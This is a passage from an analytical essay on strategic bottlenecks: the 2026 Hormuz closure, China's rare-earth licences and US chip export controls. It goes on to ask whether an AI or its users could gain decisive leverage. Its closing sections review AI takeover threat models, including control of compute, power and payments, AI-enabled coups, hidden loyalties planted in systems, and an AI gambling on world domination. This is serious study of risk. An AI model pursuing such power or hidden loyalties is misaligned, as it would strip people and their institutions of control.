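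### How Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz

The strait lies between Iran and Oman and is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Before the war, ships carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through it, nearly a fifth of world supply, along with about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas.

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. American military chiefs had warned President Trump in briefings beforehand that Iran might respond by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Trump expected Iran to give in before closing the strait, and thought that the US military could reopen it if Iran did close it. Both parts of this causal forecast were wrong.

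Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guard was warning ships by radio not to pass. Drones, missiles, speedboats and mines made the threat believable, but Iran did not have to stop every ship. Insurers withdrew cover on 5 March, and most owners then kept their ships away. Oil and gas loadings in the Gulf fell from more than 20 million barrels a day in February to 3.8 million by early April, according to GTR's *Oil demand plummets and inventories shrink amid Middle East crisis*.

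| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February to 4 March | War begins; Iran warns ships away, then declares the strait closed |
| 8 April | The US and Iran agree a ceasefire that is meant to reopen the strait |
| 13 April | Talks fail and the US Navy blockades Iranian ports |
| 17 to 18 April | Iran opens the strait to commercial ships, then closes it again |
| 17 June | The two presidents sign a memorandum to end the war and both blockades |
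| 20 June | Iran says it has closed the strait again; the US military denies it |
| 6 to 8 July | Attacks damage several ships and the truce collapses |
| 14 July | The US resumes its blockade |
| 25 August | US officials say the navy has cleared mines from the main shipping lanes |
| October to November | Oil exports recover while attacks on ships reach record levels |

### How far the strait has reopened

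By December, one could describe the strait as almost closed or mostly open, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Share of pre-war level | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ships visible by their transponders | 6% | Early December |
| All ships, including those reported by the US | About 35% | Mid-November |
| Fuel exports from the Gulf | About 67% | 1 to 25 November |
| Crude oil exports from the Gulf | 88% | 1 to 25 November |

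The first figure comes from EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026), and the second from Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026). The export figures are preliminary tanker-tracking data from gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November as Ship Attacks Stay Near* (2026).

Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, reported in September that many crews switch off their transponders to avoid attack. A count of visible ships therefore misses much of the traffic. Ship counts also don't measure how much oil is moving. About 138 ships a day used the strait before the war, but seven of the largest tankers, each carrying 2 million barrels, could hold a whole day of the Gulf's crude exports in November. Some of the exported oil also bypasses the strait through pipelines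 to ports outside it.

These differences explain why *Mideast oil exports exceeded pre-Iran war levels* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported a full recovery in early October, while the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, put that month's Gulf exports 26 per cent below normal. The newspaper's figure covered only crude oil and left out Iran, while the IEA's also included refined fuels, which recovered much more slowly.

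The route is still dangerous. By early December the UN's shipping agency had confirmed 147 incidents and 26 deaths since the war began. At least 18 crude tankers came under attack in November, compared with at least 19 in October.

### What the closure damaged

In March the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) called the war "the largest supply disruption in the history of the global oil market". Producers that could not ship their oil ran out of storage and had to stop pumping. World supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March, to 97 million, and by another 1.8 million in April. By November the market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to IEA figures reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The oil losses averaged more than 10 million barrels a day.

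The losses were very uneven. The table gives crude production in millions of barrels a day, from the IEA's monthly reports.

| Country | February | April | July | Change, February to April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 2.54 | 0.57 | 1.74 | −78% |
| Iraq | 4.50 | 1.35 | 2.88 | −70% |
| Saudi Arabia | 10.40 | 6.98 | 8.24 | −33% |
| Iran | 3.59 | 3.51 | 2.63 | −2% |

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send some of their oil to terminals outside the strait, though the UAE lost about a third of its output. Kuwait and Iraq had far less capacity to do this. All four countries faced the same closure, so the comparison is good evidence that a bottleneck's power depends on the alternatives. But the comparison is imperfect because Iran also attacked oil facilities in the region and damaged some countries more than others.

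The shortage spread well beyond crude oil. Jet fuel prices nearly tripled when Gulf exports stopped, and petrochemical plants made less plastic because they ran short of naphtha and liquefied petroleum gas. Many households in India and East Africa cook with the same gas. Up to 30 per cent of internationally traded fertiliser normally passes through the strait. Prices of fertiliser, aluminium and helium rose sharply, according to Kyiv Post's *IMF Projects Three Iran War Economic Scenarios*.

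Refined fuels were harder to replace than crude. The IEA reported in August that the Middle East, Russia and Asia together had exported 670,000 fewer barrels of jet fuel a day in July than a year earlier, a drop equal to 34 per cent of world jet fuel trade. Part of that drop came from Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries rather than from Hormuz. In mid-November European diesel still cost about $180 a barrel, 77 per cent more than before the war, even though the IEA by then expected an overall oil surplus. A forecaster who looked only at total barrels would have missed the diesel shortage.

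### How the world made up for the missing oil

On 11 March the IEA's member countries agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the largest release ever. This was enough to replace lost Gulf output at April's rate for about 28 days. World stocks, including commercial ones, fell by 410 million barrels between the start of the war and the end of July, or 2.7 million a day. Gulf production was at least 8 million barrels a day below normal throughout, so stocks covered less than a third of the loss.

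Other producers supplied some of the rest. Between February and May, countries around the Atlantic raised their crude exports by 3.5 million barrels a day, according to the IEA's May report, and the US temporarily waived sanctions on Russian oil already at sea. Before the war, the world had also been producing more oil than it used, which provided some slack.

Refiners and consumers did much of the remaining adjustment. China's seaborne crude imports fell by 3.6 million barrels a day between February and April, and Japan's by 1.9 million. In May the IEA expected world demand in the second quarter to be about 2.4 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. By August it put the fall at 4.9 million, about twice its earlier forecast. That fall includes people who wanted fuel and could not get it, and a factory can use less oil by closing as well as by finding a substitute.

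Governments decided when to release reserves and waive sanctions, but no central planner designed the response as a whole. Thousands of producers, refiners and shipowners could see from higher prices where oil was most valuable, much as Hayek described with tin.

### What the oil forecasts got wrong

In December 2025 the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) forecast that oil demand would grow by 860,000 barrels a day in 2026. The table shows, in millions of barrels a day, how the agency's forecasts for 2026 changed after the war began. The June figures come from S&P Global and from World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026).

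| Month of forecast | Change in supply in 2026 | Change in demand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| May | −3.9 | −0.4 |
| June | −3.9 | −1.1 |
| August | −4.3 | −1.6 |

In the March forecast, supply fell by 8 million barrels a day that month but still grew over the year. A loss of that size lowers the year's average by about 0.7 million barrels a day for each month it lasts, so the forecast could be right only if the strait reopened within a few months. In May the IEA assumed that flows would gradually resume over the summer. The June forecast came out on the day the two presidents signed their memorandum, and the truce collapsed three weeks later.

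The IEA was good at estimating how much oil was missing but not how long the disruption would last, which depended on decisions in Tehran, Washington and Jerusalem. Its forecasts are best read as conditional on an assumption that turned out to be false. It also erred in the other direction, by underestimating how fast exports would recover. In November it changed its fourth-quarter forecast from a deficit to a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day, because Gulf exports had recovered faster than it expected even as the attacks continued.

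Traders had the same difficulty. Crude cost about $72 a barrel before the war, and North Sea oil reached $144 in April. By the start of July it was back to about $71, as if the crisis were over. It rose to $105 by 23 July and $136 in October, then fell to around $93 by mid-November. The early July price was a poor guide to the next three weeks, but a single failure doesn't show that traders misjudged the odds.

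### Growth: the right number for the wrong reason

In April the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (IMF (2026)) gave three forecasts of world economic growth in 2026: 3.1 per cent if the war was short, 2.5 per cent in an "adverse" case and about 2 per cent in a "severe" case. The short-war forecast had oil averaging $82 a barrel, according to The Jerusalem Post. The severe case assumed oil at $110 in 2026 and $125 in 2027, Gulf Daily News reported.

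The war was not short, but in October the IMF still forecast global growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Strong investment in AI had offset the energy shock, even with oil above $100 a barrel.

We can't tell from the growth figure alone whether the closure did little harm or AI investment offset the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI investment added half a percentage point more to growth than the IMF had expected in April. Growth in the adverse case would then have been 3.0 per cent, almost the same as the October forecast, and the IMF's estimate of the war's effect would have been about right. If AI investment added only what the IMF had expected, the IMF greatly overestimated the damage.

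The figure is also a world average, so a poor country that imports its fuel and fertiliser can suffer badly without changing it much. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) attributes the better forecast to the resilience of advanced economies and reports that low-income countries remained vulnerable.

### What Iran gained

At first Iran hurt its neighbours far more than itself. In March, Iraq's oil output fell by nearly two thirds, while Iran's rose slightly to 3.63 million barrels a day. Iran also let through ships from countries it considered friendly, and in May it set up an authority to decide who could pass.

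The American counter-blockade, which applied to ships going to and from Iranian ports, removed this advantage. By June Iran was producing 2.3 million barrels a day, 36 per cent less than in February. Air strikes may account for some of the fall.

The main concession Iran won from the US was the June memorandum, after which Washington lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil. It reimposed them in July, when the truce collapsed, and soon resumed the blockade. It is uncertain whether the closure won the memorandum, since both sides also had other reasons to stop fighting. The closure may have shortened the first round of the war or deterred attacks, but export figures would not measure either effect.

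The threat also became somewhat less effective as Iran kept using it. More ships began to take a southern route near Oman, and crews learned to avoid detection. On 1 October the data company Kpler reported in *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026) that crude flows were near their pre-war level, though no agreement was in sight. Attacks peaked that month. Iran was therefore attacking more ships but holding back less crude, which was a serious weakness because it wanted to control the level of exports.

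Restricting a bottleneck may drive customers away in the longer run. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, includes a scenario in which shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stays dangerous for years. In that scenario, the need for oil shipped through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million in 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The agency does not present this as a forecast, and it has had to revise much shorter-range figures every few months.

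### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. A few of them go into small, powerful magnets that manufacturers need for electric motors, sensors and weapons. The metals are not especially rare, but China does about 90 per cent of the world's refining and makes a similar share of the magnets.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exporters had to say who would use the goods and for what. The rule applied to every country, and officials could tighten or loosen it by approving applications more slowly or more quickly. This gave China much finer control than Iran had over the strait, where Iran's main tool was attacking ships. Chinese officials also learned from the applications which foreign firms depended on which materials.

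By May, China's magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan, and several European parts makers stopped production lines. Magnets are a very small part of a car's cost, but a carmaker that runs out of them has no quick substitute and cannot finish its cars.

American carmakers had warned in May that factories would soon have to close. The stoppages that followed were limited, but nobody can tell whether the warning was exaggerated, because China eased the restrictions before stocks ran out everywhere. The IMF judged in its April 2026 report that disrupting rare-earth supplies would cause "sizable" losses of output. That judgement comes from economic analysis, and the truce prevented a full test of it.

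The US first retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane. In June the two sides agreed that China would approve more licences and the US would lift these restrictions. In October China announced a much wider scheme, which covered five more rare earths and some foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. After meeting President Xi Jinping on 30 October, Trump cut one existing tariff from 20 to 10 per cent and suspended a new rule that extended American export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the October scheme for a year but kept the April licence requirements.

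Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows a restriction followed by concessions, although several of the concessions only reversed steps that Washington had taken during the dispute. The restriction also gave China's customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, at nearly twice the market price at the time. Without such a guarantee, China could lower its prices and drive a new competitor out of business. But refineries and magnet plants take years to build, so China's leverage will probably fade slowly.

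### American controls on advanced chips

In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, to slow China's progress in military technology and AI. The US did not offer to lift the controls in return for a particular concession, so their success should be measured by how much they delay that progress. Supporters expected the controls to keep China well behind, while critics expected them to push China into building its own chip industry, and both could be right over different periods.

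The clearest effect has been on manufacturing. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories have found ways to make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this costs more and produces more defective chips.

Slowing Chinese AI itself proved harder, because companies found several ways round the rules. The 2022 controls limited a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with a legal version for China that had slower connections, a simple case of Goodhart's law with the legal limit as the target. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a highly capable model on about 2,000 of these chips. The US banned them in 2023, but Chinese firms had already bought many. Smugglers also brought banned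 chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, a range so wide that it shows how little regulators knew about the trade.

Renting chips abroad was simpler. The controls mainly covered where a chip went and who owned it, so a Chinese company could train a model over the internet using chips in a Malaysian data centre. Oil and magnets can't be used remotely in this way, because the customer must physically receive them.

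A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If so, Moonshot relied heavily on the access, and the earlier controls left a large gap. But the sources may want the rule relaxed, and the rule is only two weeks old, so nobody has measured its effect.

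China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals. In April 2025 the US banned sales of another Nvidia chip with reduced performance, then allowed them again in July. The commerce secretary linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets. China had used its control of magnet supplies to loosen American controls on chips.

### Comparing the three cases

Iran caused the fastest damage. Most tankers stopped within days, whereas carmakers began to run out of magnets about seven weeks after China's first controls. A chip shortage does damage over years, because companies can keep using the chips they have. Existing stocks account for much of the difference in timing, and a forecaster who doesn't know their size can predict the damage correctly but be wrong about when it will happen.

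Ranking the cases by speed of substitution gives a different order. Oil from Brazil can replace much of the oil from Kuwait, so buyers adapted within months to the largest loss of oil supply on record. Refined fuels took longer to replace, and replacing China's magnet industry will take years. For chips, the easiest substitute was access to the same chips in another country.

All three restrictions provoked retaliation in kind, and each time the other side targeted something the first state needed. China won the most useful concessions because it could offer to restore supplies quickly, and its licensing system let it do so in stages. Iran's offer to restore supplies was less credible after it had reopened and closed the strait several times. The US sought only delay and got it, though how much is unclear.

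Generalising from these cases is risky. They are prominent because a state carried out its threat and other countries felt the effects. A threat that succeeds in private leaves no shortage to study, and neither does one that a government considers and drops. Omitting the private successes makes bottlenecks look weaker than they are, while omitting the dropped threats makes them look stronger. Two of the three cases also belong to a single dispute between the US and China, so the three are closer to two independent examples.

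The cases also don't show what each restriction achieved on its own. Iran closed the strait in the middle of a war, China's controls coincided with record tariffs, and Chinese AI companies might have advanced at a similar pace for other reasons. All three disputes were still unresolved in December 2026. An assessment of Hormuz written on 1 July, when oil was at $71 and a memorandum had been signed, would have been out of date within ten days.

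## Whether control of bottlenecks could give a planner decisive leverage

Iran, China and the United States each hurt other countries by restricting a bottleneck, but none of them gained general control over the countries it hurt. A planner with advanced AI might do better. It might gain decisive leverage, meaning enough power over others to get its way on the matters that count, despite their resistance. The argument has four premises:

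1. A planner does not have to predict a whole society in order to control it.
2. A few bottlenecks, such as computing power, electricity, payments and key materials, support most of the rest.
3. Whoever controls these bottlenecks can compel others to obey.
4. A capable AI system, or people using one, could gain that control.

This version combines ideas from several authors, most of whom defend only part of it.

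The first premise is true of some kinds of control. A jailer can keep a prisoner in a locked cell without predicting what the prisoner will think or say, but cannot use the lock to make the prisoner write a good novel. Similarly, being able to stop a flow of money or electricity does not let a planner decide what people do instead.

### Who controls the hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why the world economy has bottlenecks although nobody planned them. Newcomers to a network tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. Its users grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that left would struggle to reach the others, even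 if it had a better system.

Farrell and Newman call the use of such hubs for coercion "weaponized interdependence". One form is the chokepoint effect, in which a state cuts others off from a hub. In 2018, for example, the US reimposed sanctions on Iran that also applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America. It could do this largely because of its central place in world finance. The other is the panopticon effect, in which a state that controls a hub observes what passes through it. This information could be especially valuable to a planner that relies on feedback control.

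A state also needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and institutions that can use that authority. With its allies' agreement, the US could collect information from SWIFT and have banks excluded from it. On the internet it could collect information, but it had no institutions for making American companies cut other countries off. The EU had SWIFT on its own territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could exclude banks only when its members agreed unanimously. An AI system that took over a hub's computers would have a similar problem, because banks, engineers and courts could stop accepting its instructions.

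The second premise is hard to apply because it is not always clear what counts as a bottleneck. Farrell and Newman gave oil as an example of a market with no single point of control. Oil does have many sellers, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed that many of them depended on one shipping route. The rapid turnover among Hungary's riskiest firms suggests that a planner could also waste effort on a former bottleneck.

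### How much a threat can obtain

Drezner (2020) writes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that weaponized interdependence gives a state "a bargaining advantage over others". The third premise is a much stronger claim, as a simple calculation shows.

Imagine that the controller of a payment network threatens to cut off a country unless it makes a concession. Being cut off would cost the country D a month for T months, until it had built a substitute. The country puts the chance of being cut off at p if it refuses and r if it agrees. Refusing therefore costs pDT on average. Agreeing costs rDT plus the cost of the concession, C. Agreeing is cheaper only if

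C < (p − r) × D × T.

The table shows the largest concession worth making if being cut off costs £2 billion a month.

| Situation | p | r | T | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country believes both the threat and the promise | 90% | 10% | 10 months | £16 billion |
| Country doubts the threat | 40% | 10% | 10 months | £6 billion |
| Country doubts the promise | 90% | 60% | 10 months | £6 billion |
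| Country can build a substitute quickly | 90% | 10% | 3 months | £4.8 billion |

For whoever controls a bottleneck, the promise to restore the flow matters as much as the threat to stop it. This fits the recent cases, in which China won more useful concessions than Iran.

Threats also work better for limited demands than for surrender. A country can still resist the next demand after cutting a tariff, but not after handing over its army or its power stations. Surrender therefore gives it little protection, so r rises towards p while C becomes enormous. Real governments do not follow the formula exactly. Leaders may resist out of pride even when this harms their country more than agreeing would, or give in early because they fear losing office.

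Using a bottleneck also gives others a reason to stop relying on it. Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to isolate themselves, retaliate or build alternatives. They noted that a US decision to cut off the Chinese company ZTE seemed to have made China's government reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. They thought American power would be most at risk if European allies left the shared networks, because those allies control some hubs and could build others. In 2025, Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* described the US as a target of the kind of coercion it had used on others.

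A planner might avoid this by restricting several bottlenecks at once, before anyone could adapt. A country that had lost its payment system would find it harder to buy replacement generators, so both the damage and the time to recover could grow. If D tripled and T doubled in the first row of the table, the largest concession worth making would rise from £16 billion to £96 billion. Targets could use AI to find substitutes faster, but they would still have to build refineries and power lines, and the time this takes favours the attacker.

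However, each extra bottleneck a planner restricts also harms more people who could retaliate. In the recent cases of Hormuz, rare earths and chips, no state restricted every major bottleneck at once, so these cases are weak evidence that such an attack would fail.

### How an AI might gain control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a more extreme form of power, a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI with this advantage could create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy.

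Bostrom takes this possibility seriously mainly because AI progress might become extremely fast. If the leading project's capability doubled every year, a rival three months behind would be about 16 per cent less capable. If it doubled every week, the same rival would be behind by a factor of about 8,000, and the leader could act before anyone caught up.

In a reply published with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group tends to sell its invention, because the invention is worth more when more people use it, and the rest of the world can do more research than the group. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same reasoning, a company with $100 billion would need a 100-fold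 jump, so his objection has weakened as AI companies have grown.

One participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it could dominate a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. Owning the most productive computers therefore gives little security unless the owner can also defend them. The computers also need electricity and replacement chips, so the people who control those supplies could use them against an AI.

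People might help an AI overcome this weakness. Another participant compared a takeover to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Others pointed out that disease helped the Spanish and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could find allies in the same way, for example by advising one side in a war. A planner may therefore need only part of a society to cooperate, provided the rest cannot unite against it.

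Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove much of the need for human allies. People who try to seize a state have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, some units refused to act against the opposition, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with enough capable AI workers would be less vulnerable to such refusals.

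Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or army later adopted. Or a small group could keep the best AI for strategy, weapons and hacking to itself. To reduce these dangers, they recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups and giving several independent parties access to the most powerful systems.

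This is a stronger case for the fourth premise than one based on superhuman foresight, because the AI's main contribution is obedient labour. The case depends on how much work institutions have already handed over to AI. AI would still need capable robots or willing people to guard buildings, repair power lines and arrest opponents. Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one state, which other states could still resist.

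### The case against long-range foresight

Barak and Edelman base their doubts about AI's long-range strategy on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world, requires planning over long periods and across many people.

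Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from people only if two hypotheses were true. The first is that there will be powerful AI systems with long-term goals. The second is that in several key fields only such systems can be powerful, so people using short-term AI would fall far behind. Barak and Edelman accept the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. They stress that people opposing such an AI would have AI engineers and advisers, and might use AI to make important computer systems much harder to hack.

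Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two companies staffed by AI engineers, one run by a human with AI advisers and the other by an AI. In the first, an adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, and the managers could check both the reasoning and the results. The AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that nobody else could understand, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen after searching a vast number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies lose most of their value outside games, because events soon diverge from anything the plan anticipated.

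Their remaining reasons concern how developers build AI:

- Developers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a system with long-term goals.
- Data and hardware may limit performance, so a system could not improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its own code.
- Distant rewards provide little to learn from. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, 60 per cent of attempts survive ten steps but only 0.6 per cent survive a hundred.
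- Developers will therefore train some powerful systems on short-term objectives, and this training will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless the goal is linked to those objectives.

Barak and Edelman's claims about training are the most outdated. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it widely to train language model agents. Their claim about foresight has held up better, because AI forecasters have matched the best human forecasters mainly on questions that resolve within months.

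AI Impacts replies that intelligence still helps when detailed prediction is impossible, because finding good rules of thumb and applying them well is difficult. On this view, Barak and Edelman show that AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. A reader of their essay added that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. This is logically correct, but the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy before trying it.

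The argument from foresight offers only limited reassurance about a planner who uses bottlenecks, because closing a bottleneck, watching the effects and adjusting the restriction are mostly short-term tasks. Computing power is a special bottleneck because the people resisting the planner need it to run their own AI. If one group controlled nearly all of it, its opponents would no longer have comparable tools.

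### Losing influence without a planner

People could also lose control of the main bottlenecks without anyone seizing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their labour. Wages and other payments for work make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. States also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

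If AI replaced most of this labour, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want. Companies that kept people in charge might lose to faster rivals, and countries would face similar pressure. No planner has to foresee the result, because each company or government can act for its own immediate benefit. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

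Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that increases the danger but none that reduces it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist. Their beliefs can change events even when wrong. In an example he takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, a false rumour that a bank is failing makes customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Expectations about AI could similarly cause a sudden political conflict, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before AI could do what people feared.

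Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt it would be enough. Companies enriched by AI could spend more on influencing politics and culture, while governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. Neither paper measures which effect would be stronger. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could lead to a violent struggle as easily as to better institutions.

### Four aims and the foresight they need

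How much a planner must predict depends on what it wants.

| Aim | What the planner must predict | Usefulness of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Whether stopping a flow will cause damage | Often unnecessary |
| Coercion | What the target will concede and how it will retaliate | High, if the planner can adjust the threat |
| Seizing power | Who will obey and who will resist at the critical time | Limited, because a first failure may be final |
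| Running a society well | How many policies will affect people with different wishes | Essential, over many years |

Disruption needs the least foresight. Iran could stop most tankers without knowing how far oil prices would rise. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destroying or threatening to destroy, because the dominant power may also have to be safe from future attacks.

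Coercion requires predicting how a fairly small number of decision-makers will respond to pressure. Seizing power also requires judging whether soldiers, officials or AI systems will follow orders. Running a society well is the hardest of the three, for the reasons Hayek gave. But a ruler can stay in power for decades while managing the economy badly, as North Korea's rulers have, so the difficulty of good central planning offers little protection against tyranny.

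Poor prediction reduces some dangers, because it ruins plans that depend on a long chain of particular events and may deter a cautious planner from acting at all. But it can also lead an overconfident planner to start something disastrous. People discussing Grace's summary disagreed about whether the US could have dominated the world by attacking the Soviet Union soon after 1945, when only the US had nuclear weapons. One thought it might have worked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses in 1941 and 1942 and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the second was right, a US government that acted on the first view would have killed vast numbers of people without gaining control.

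Attitudes to risk also matter. Bostrom suggests that an AI might be more willing than a human government to gamble on world domination. One participant gave the example of a 50 per cent chance of control and a 50 per cent chance of destruction, which a government would probably refuse but an AI might accept.

Bad forecasts can make a successful takeover more likely. For example, if 20 groups each had a 5 per cent chance of success but would try to seize power only if they thought their chance was above 30 per cent, accurate forecasts would deter them all. If errors led four of them to try, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 19 per cent. On average, nearly four attempts would fail, and any of these could do great harm. But better forecasts would also help a group with a good chance of success to recognise it.
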